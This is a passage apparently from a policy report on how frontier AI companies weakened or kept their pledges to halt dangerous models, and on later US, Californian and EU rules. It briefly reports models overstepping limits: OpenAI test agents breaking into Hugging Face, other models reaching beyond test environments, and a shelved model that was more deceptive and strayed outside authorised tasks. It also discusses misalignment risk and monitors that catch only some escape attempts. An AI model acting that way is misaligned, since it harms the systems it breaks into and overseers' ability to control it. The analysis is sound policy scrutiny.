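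To illustrate the requirements, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The policy itself mainly cites competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected to face that choice and did not want to pause.

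Anthropic considered keeping the old wording and making it easy to satisfy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### Later versions

After readers asked what the rewrite meant for pausing, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require a pause. This states an intention and leaves the decision entirely with Anthropic.

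Other revisions strengthened outside oversight. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. All staff with regular clearance could previously read the completely unredacted reports, however, and in July Anthropic restricted them to a group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

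Anthropic has done some of what it promised in exchange for the pause. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports that it met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards and tested it against the combined findings of outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws.

In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shows some willingness to publish uncomfortable judgements. It calls it "very unlikely" that its models have an undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that they pursue harmful goals in most circumstances. If they do, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

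In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader of Anthropic's old policy would have expected a consequence, such as a delay, but under the new policy a critical review has no automatic effect on what Anthropic trains or releases.

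### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework had simple rules for stopping, based on a model's risk score after safeguards. The second version, published in April 2025, still requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level.

The same version added a clause that lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

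OpenAI's clause is tighter than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024. OpenAI has to confirm that the triggering event has already happened, while Anthropic could have acted when a rival was only on track to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it can relax them, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI's could still be very weak.

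Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework days before the Seoul summit. Google said that if a model came close to a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability unprotected. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote only that its response *may* involve a hold. It also described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too.

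Anthropic's version 3.0 drew much the same distinction a year later and received far more attention. Presentation may explain the difference in attention, since Google made the change in a few sentences of a longer document, while Anthropic had built its reputation on the commitment it was dropping.

Meta's first framework, written in February 2025, has one of the plainest commitments to halt on paper. Meta will stop developing a model that presents a "critical" risk and will not release one that presents a "high" risk. But a model is critical only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the danger, so a model does not qualify if a competitor's model already makes the same catastrophe possible. Meta therefore doesn't need a separate competitor clause, because the threshold already includes a comparison with rivals.

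| Date | Company | Effect on the promise to halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Exit for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Exit if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk |
| February 2025 | Google | A hold becomes optional, and some safeguards depend on other companies |
| February 2025 | Meta | Halt applies only to dangers that its model uniquely enables |
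| April 2025 | OpenAI | Exit if a rival has gone ahead without comparable safeguards, with conditions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general duty to pause |

Most of these changes came after the January 2025 inauguration, but Google and Meta published theirs within about two weeks of it, too soon for the new administration's policies to have influenced the drafting much.

### The Future of Life Institute's index and METR's comparison

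Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to halt.

The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and has since campaigned against building superintelligence under present conditions, so it could be expected to judge any loosening severely. But this finding, unlike a letter grade, can be checked against the companies' own documents, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support it. Meta's text of February 2025 fits the description less well, because Meta had included the comparison with rivals from the beginning.

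"Weakened or voided" also covers very different cases. OpenAI still has a rule that requires it to stop at a named level, though it can make an exception if it announces it. Anthropic no longer has a general rule of this kind.

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks is more reassuring. It lists conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development among the elements that frameworks commonly contain. Only nine of the twelve have capability thresholds, so no more than nine can tie a halt to one. The comparison helps identify companies that never wrote a halt provision, such as those whose frameworks have no thresholds. It is less useful for judging how firm a provision is, because Google's optional hold and an unconditional promise both count as conditions for halting. The comparison also predates Anthropic's rewrite by two months.

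### The defence of version 3.0 and the objections

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. Williams and Freund quote him acknowledging that moving away from the implied commitment to pause was "the biggest change". One argument they relay is that Anthropic's staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because crossing it could have forced the company to pause. Without that penalty, the argument goes, they can describe the risk more honestly. The near miss with Opus 4.6 makes this argument credible, since Anthropic itself complained that its judgement in that case was too subjective.

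Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it, on balance. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, which would have meant falling behind; keep the commitment but use the exit, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding; or admit that it was unlikely to pause and offer more transparency in return. They prefer the third, partly because they never thought a pause was likely, and they point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

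They don't consider that Anthropic could have dropped the promise to stop *developing* dangerous models but kept the promise not to *release* them. Version 3.0 gave up both. Holding back a release loses the company money and customers, but it can continue its research, so the argument that a responsible developer would lose its ability to study safety is weaker here. A long delay could still leave that research short of funds.

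Williams and Freund also list serious objections. Under the old commitment, releasing an inadequately protected model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's other promises. And although the company says that only collective action will work, its lobbying for regulation seemed to them to fall short of what that argument requires.

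They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in exchange. OpenAI and Google had loosened theirs about a year earlier, so their changes may have partly influenced this one. xAI did remove its numerical thresholds four months after version 3.0 but has not publicly connected the two.

### Models held back in 2026

The companies still held back some models. Anthropic never made Claude Mythos Preview public, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive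 and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

Cancelling the release put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a close race, even though its framework would have allowed it to lower some safeguards if a rival had done the same. The decision is weaker evidence that the Seoul promise influenced the company. OpenAI continued the line of development and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

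Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring, and that the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied by January. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause on new advanced models in general.

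Anthropic paused alone nine months after saying that it could not commit to doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei (2026) calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". He still considers a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He wants a slower pace, preferably under a law that applies to everyone. Johnson thinks the delay was partly meant to nudge other companies to call for a wider halt.

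The pause supports Karnofsky's side in one respect, because it shows that a company can hold back a model without a rule forcing it to. But six weeks is short compared with the delay that very strong security might require. Anthropic also chose when the pause began and will end it when satisfied with its own progress. Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met a published condition for resuming.

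### Are the changes a breach of paragraph IV?

The case for a breach rests on the promise's absolute wording. The companies committed, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model "at all", with no exception for competition, although at least one of them already had such an exception in its own policy. A company can replace one safeguard with another and still aim to keep risk below a threshold, but reserving the right to go ahead above the threshold changes that goal. Anthropic says that its Risk Reports will acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the dangers that other developers create, so it is preparing for the situation in which paragraph IV requires it to stop.

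The Seoul preamble gives the evolving science as the reason approaches may change, but the companies' main reason for changing theirs was competition.

The opposite case rests on the wide reading of the same preamble, which lets a company revise even the promise to halt if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic explained its revision in detail on the day it took effect, and OpenAI announced its competitor clause openly. Anthropic also gave a scientific reason for its revision, arguing that current tests often cannot establish whether a model has crossed a threshold.

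The companies can add that they choose their own thresholds. Nothing agreed at Seoul stopped them from measuring only the danger that a model adds to what already exists, as Meta does. A very dangerous model can then fall below the threshold if a rival's model is already as dangerous. This is probably allowed, but it oddly means that the promise restrains only the first company to reach a dangerous capability.

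The second case is somewhat stronger on the wording, because the preamble is loosely written. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the promise, but the text leaves room for a revision made openly and with reasons. Google's position is weaker than it looks, because companies agreed in paragraph IV to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and Google has said only what it "may" do.

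None of the four companies has withdrawn from the Seoul commitments or publicly invoked a competitor clause to release a model. A company that invoked one while calling the risk unacceptable would find it difficult to argue that it was still managing the risk "effectively", as Outcome 1 of the Seoul text requires under any reading of the preamble.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is the closest thing to a real test of this promise. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which its April 2025 framework requires a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. It kept its promise if it had specified those safeguards before the release and they work. UK AISI's results from 1 December do not show whether they work, because the institute tested the model with the safeguards switched off.

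## What did the companies sign when Washington returned to voluntary pledges in 2026?

On 29 September 2026, six American AI companies signed a one-page safety pledge with President Trump at the White House. No foreign government is a party to it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The pledge is stricter than the Seoul commitments on auditing and board duties. But its reported terms include no thresholds, no promise to halt and no published safety framework, all of which the six companies had already agreed to under the Seoul commitments.

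The document's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the same day ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### The summer's break-ins and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had linked it to its own testing, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

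An open letter with 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier laboratories warned that the world might need "the option to buy time" if AI began to automate AI research. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would bind everyone at once and make it possible to verify a slowdown. Experts told Fortune that the laboratories wanted government involved because a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

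In September, many of the executives who later met Trump publicly called for slower frontier AI development, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By the middle of the month, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Those talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

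The accord meets little of this demand. It has no testing body and no means of verifying a slowdown, and it covers only the companies that chose to sign. Legislation could have filled these gaps, but Trump opposed it and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

### Meta's draft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for the accord while talking to Johnson at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping of China in the week before the signing. He discussed it with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. This account comes from Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, which draws on reports in Semafor and Politico that relied on unnamed people familiar with the events.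 Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

If that account is right, Washington's return to voluntary pledges is weak evidence that companies make safety promises because their home government demands them. In 2023 the Biden administration sought the commitments and the companies agreed, whereas this time a company wrote the pledge and the administration adopted it. The government's change of attitude still mattered, because an executive would have had little reason to offer such a text to the White House in early 2025.

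Zuckerberg's authorship may also help explain why the text includes neither thresholds nor rules on when to stop. Six competitors had to accept the draft within days, and their safety frameworks differ most on those two points, so a text without them was easier to agree on. No report says that Zuckerberg left them out for that reason.

Five of the eleven American companies that signed at Seoul did not sign the accord: Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Inflection AI and Magic. The absences of Amazon and Microsoft matter most because both have published frameworks with thresholds. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. Both companies' Seoul promises still stand, but neither company has promised to hire an auditor.

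All six companies that signed the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments, but the accord's reported terms do not mention those commitments. The accord therefore neither renews them nor releases anyone from them.

### The four layers

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail.

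1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
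3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

Several companies would have to build some of this from nothing, as the zeros for internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest.

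The board committee also addresses a problem that was in the news on the day of the signing. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If auditors report directly to independent directors, executives will find it harder to ignore a warning or keep it to themselves.

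The weak point is the phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a company builds a monitor that reliably catches one in ten of a model's attempts to get into outside systems. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended. To call it inadequate, the auditor would need a limit on acceptable risk, and the accord doesn't set one.

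Under the Seoul text, by contrast, companies promise to set such limits, but no auditor has to check whether they have stayed within them. A company that took both promises seriously could have its auditor test its models against the thresholds in its own framework. This would be a stronger check than either document provides alone, but the accord's reported terms don't require it. NVIDIA's framework also had no capability thresholds when METR last compared companies' frameworks.

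### The accord beside the Seoul text

| Subject | Seoul commitments | White House accord, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Companies set them in advance and explain them | None |
| Promise to halt | No development or deployment if risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None, though companies must fix problems promptly |
| Safety framework | Published by February 2025 | No duty to publish one |
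| Timing of checks | Always before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | During training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Every company has an external auditor or evaluator |
| Company boards | Not mentioned; companies assign roles, responsibilities and resources | An independent committee oversees the controls and audits |
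| Sharing of information | Public reports, with further details for trusted actors such as the home government | Reports to the board committee |
| Governments involved | Britain and South Korea collected the promises | United States only |

The accord's largest improvement on the Seoul text is that every signatory must have an independent examiner. The duty to monitor models during training is also firmer, because the reported wording omits "as appropriate". The accord also has a clause specifically about hacking, a danger that the Seoul text covers only in general terms.

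The accord is looser than the Seoul commitments about releasing a new model. Seoul signatories must assess a frontier model before they deploy it. The accord's controls apply "during training and deployment", which would probably lead a careful company to test a model before launch, but would also let a company release it first and monitor it afterwards.

The public will also learn less than it did from the Seoul frameworks. The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but auditors send their findings to directors, and the reported terms include no duty to publish them.

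The lack of a promise to halt matters less in practice than the table suggests. Most of these companies had already weakened their own promises to halt, and they still held models back when they chose to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so the accord cannot have caused that decision. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". His statement is closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul text than anything in the accord is.

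### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It is not legally binding and sets no penalties, and its original version had no timetable.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. They left open the possibility of a law but did not call for one. Trump did not sound eager for one either. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that he had promised earlier in the day never to "stifle" the technology's growth, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

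When asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission acts against businesses that mislead consumers, so it would be the obvious federal body to pursue a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't carry one out.

### Reactions

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, two of the signatories, were more cautious and called the accord "a start". Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

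Independent experts disagreed about relying on companies to police themselves. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed out that incidents like the summer's would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

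In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the document as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. But Londono found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for the accord's defenders to answer. The companies had asked for government help because none of them wanted to slow down alone, and the accord leaves each as exposed to its rivals as before. It may still do some good, because an audit is a much smaller burden than a long pause and a company can accept one even if a competitor refuses. Such promises have the best chance of surviving competition. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to, which makes the accord easier to keep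 but limits what it can change.

### A task force and a set of dates

After the signing, the administration gave a named body the job of following up, which the British and South Korean governments had not done after Seoul. Trump announced this "Super Intelligence Force" within days, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

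The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It started work with a 120-day deadline and told the laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This instruction partly fills the accord's gap on sharing information with the government, but not its gap on sharing information with the public or other countries.

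On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, citing a White House statement. SpaceX appears there in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor and announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
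| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

These dates make the accord much easier to check because, as with the Seoul deadline for frameworks, outsiders will be able to tell on a set day whether a company has announced its roadmap. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies promise only to "aim" for the board meeting. The order is also odd, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would use to judge its controls.

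None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so the accord has no record of compliance yet. The pledges remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The task force's attention gives the companies a reason, absent at Seoul, to meet the dates. That attention also ties the accord closely to one administration, which had shown little interest in frontier safety eighteen months earlier and could lose interest again.

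### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

The accord did nothing to restore the international side of the Seoul commitments. The laboratories' employees had called for international coordination in building the tools for a slowdown in their open letter, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents the week before the signing. But Trump presented AI as a contest with no second place and said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the refusal and the accord together.

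Britain tried to revive the international approach two months later. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

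By covering disclosure and independent checks, the compact would combine a strength of the Seoul text with one of the White House accord. Its four subjects do not include thresholds or a promise to halt. Its parties would be governments, so it could affect companies in a way the accord does not. The G20 includes the home governments of eighteen of the twenty Seoul signatories, all but the two from the United Arab Emirates. If those governments joined a compact that included limits on risk, the eighteen companies would have to align their thresholds with it under paragraph II of the Seoul text.

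Washington would first have to agree, and in 2025 both it and Britain declined to sign the much vaguer statement from the Paris summit. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. The binding requirements Britain was planning in January 2025 would therefore have to wait for an agreement it hopes to reach in 2027.

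## Do laws outside Washington now hold the companies to what they pledged?

California and the European Union now require the largest American AI developers to write a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. But a company may weaken its framework first if it publishes the new text and a justification. The EU's rules go further because a regulator can judge whether a framework is adequate. By early December 2026, however, the European Commission had only asked companies for information. Congress could override the state laws but not the European ones.

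### Whom the laws cover

California's lawmakers built SB 53 on what companies were already doing. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that the major developers had "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same sentence.

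Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024. When he signed SB 53 in September 2025, he cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California Assembly committee staff described SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. According to another Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required auditors to check, from 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the enacted law has no such requirement.

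| Law | Models and companies covered | In force | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same limits, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
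| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

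The American limit of 10^26 operations is the same one President Biden used in the reporting rule that President Trump revoked. None of these laws depends on where a company has its headquarters. Magic and Inflection AI probably earn too little to fall under California's main duties. NVIDIA and IBM earn far more than the $500 million revenue limit, but the law applies to them only if they have trained a large enough model.

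South Korea's law requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. But the maximum fine is trivial for a large company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### One promise in three texts

California and the EU have each written into law parts of the Seoul promise to publish a framework and keep to it (the opening pledge and paragraphs I to VI).

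Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, internal governance and outside testing. Most of these subjects were already in the Seoul commitments. The main addition is the requirement to comply with the framework, which allows California's attorney general to sue a company for breaking its own rules.

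California's law, SB 53, does not include the promise to halt. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, but the law does not make the decision depend on the result. A company must obey any rule on stopping in its own framework, but SB 53 does not impose one if the framework has none.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how a company can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk, and the Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help qualify it as one.

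Companies that sign this chapter agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. This commitment is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul text and has no competitor clause. Companies still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did at Seoul, but they must justify them to a regulator.

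| Part of the promise | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes, in full apart from justified redactions | Full text to the regulator; a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Set thresholds | Yes, with reasons | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Set criteria for acceptable risk and justify them |
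| Stop if risk is too high | Yes | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Yes, for companies that sign the chapter |
| Explain changes | Yes, in a public update | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Send the new text to the regulator with a record of changes |
| Consequence of a breach | None | Civil penalty, through the attorney general | Fine or restrictions on the model, if the company has broken the Act |

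SB 53 also covers the disclosures that fell short with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must now publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under this rule, Google could not have waited three weeks to publish a safety report. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but Google's free public release probably would not have qualified.

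Unlike the Seoul text, the law gives outsiders some ways to find out about a breach. It protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public cannot read those summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

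New York's version is stricter in several details. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. They must also file a statement of ownership with the state before operating a frontier model there, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the March 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's. The new office that enforces the act can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the requirements could still grow.

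### How far can a company weaken its framework?

Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release any model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Releasing such a model would violate SB 53. But the company could release it and still comply with the law if it first changed the rule to a promise to "weigh the benefits and risks" of release and published the new version with a justification, for instance that its rivals have no such rule.

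SB 53 sets no standard for the justification a company must give when it changes its safety framework, so a commercial reason is enough, whereas the Seoul preamble mentions only science as a reason for change. The 30 days allowed for publication also seem to run from the date of the change, so a company could work for a month under a rule the public has not seen. After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause and xAI removed its numerical thresholds, and nothing in the law prevented either change.

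At a minimum, SB 53 bars a large developer from deleting its framework, skipping any of the ten subjects it must cover, or making a materially misleading statement about whether the developer is following it. The last rule excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law is therefore much better at ensuring that frameworks exist than at keeping them strong.

California's law may encourage companies to make weak commitments. A precise rule is easy to break, and a prosecutor can easily prove the violation, but a company can hardly violate a sentence saying that it "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues found many such phrases in the frameworks before the law existed, and the law gives company lawyers a reason to add more. The small penalty limits that incentive. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered by the main duties,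 which have $500 million in revenue, and it is negligible for Google or Microsoft. Publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt companies more than the penalty.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than some companies' own thresholds. It excludes information only if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot treat a danger as outside the law merely because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same answer. Meta's February 2025 framework took the opposite approach by testing what a model *uniquely* enables.

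Weakening a framework is harder in the EU, at least on paper. The Commission's AI Office receives the new text and can ask for more information, evaluate the model and demand stronger safeguards. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The fines are also much larger. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. But a regulator still has to be willing to tell a company that its idea of acceptable risk is wrong, and the Commission has not yet publicly done so.

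### Who signed the EU Code

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse to sign must show this another way.

At the beginning of August 2025, the Commission listed six of the eleven American companies that had signed at Seoul as full signatories of the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation.

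Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Inflection AI, Magic and NVIDIA were not on the list of signatories either.

Seven American companies accepted the part of the Code that most resembles the Seoul commitments, less than six months after Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. Whether or not they shared the Commission's views, they wanted to sell in Europe, and signing was the simplest way to show that they were complying.

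Mistral, a French company, also signed the Code. It had never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the Code would require it to submit one to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk. The law may therefore have held Mistral to a promise it had not kept voluntarily, but the public could have trouble confirming this because the Code does not require full publication.

### Brussels and the research exemption

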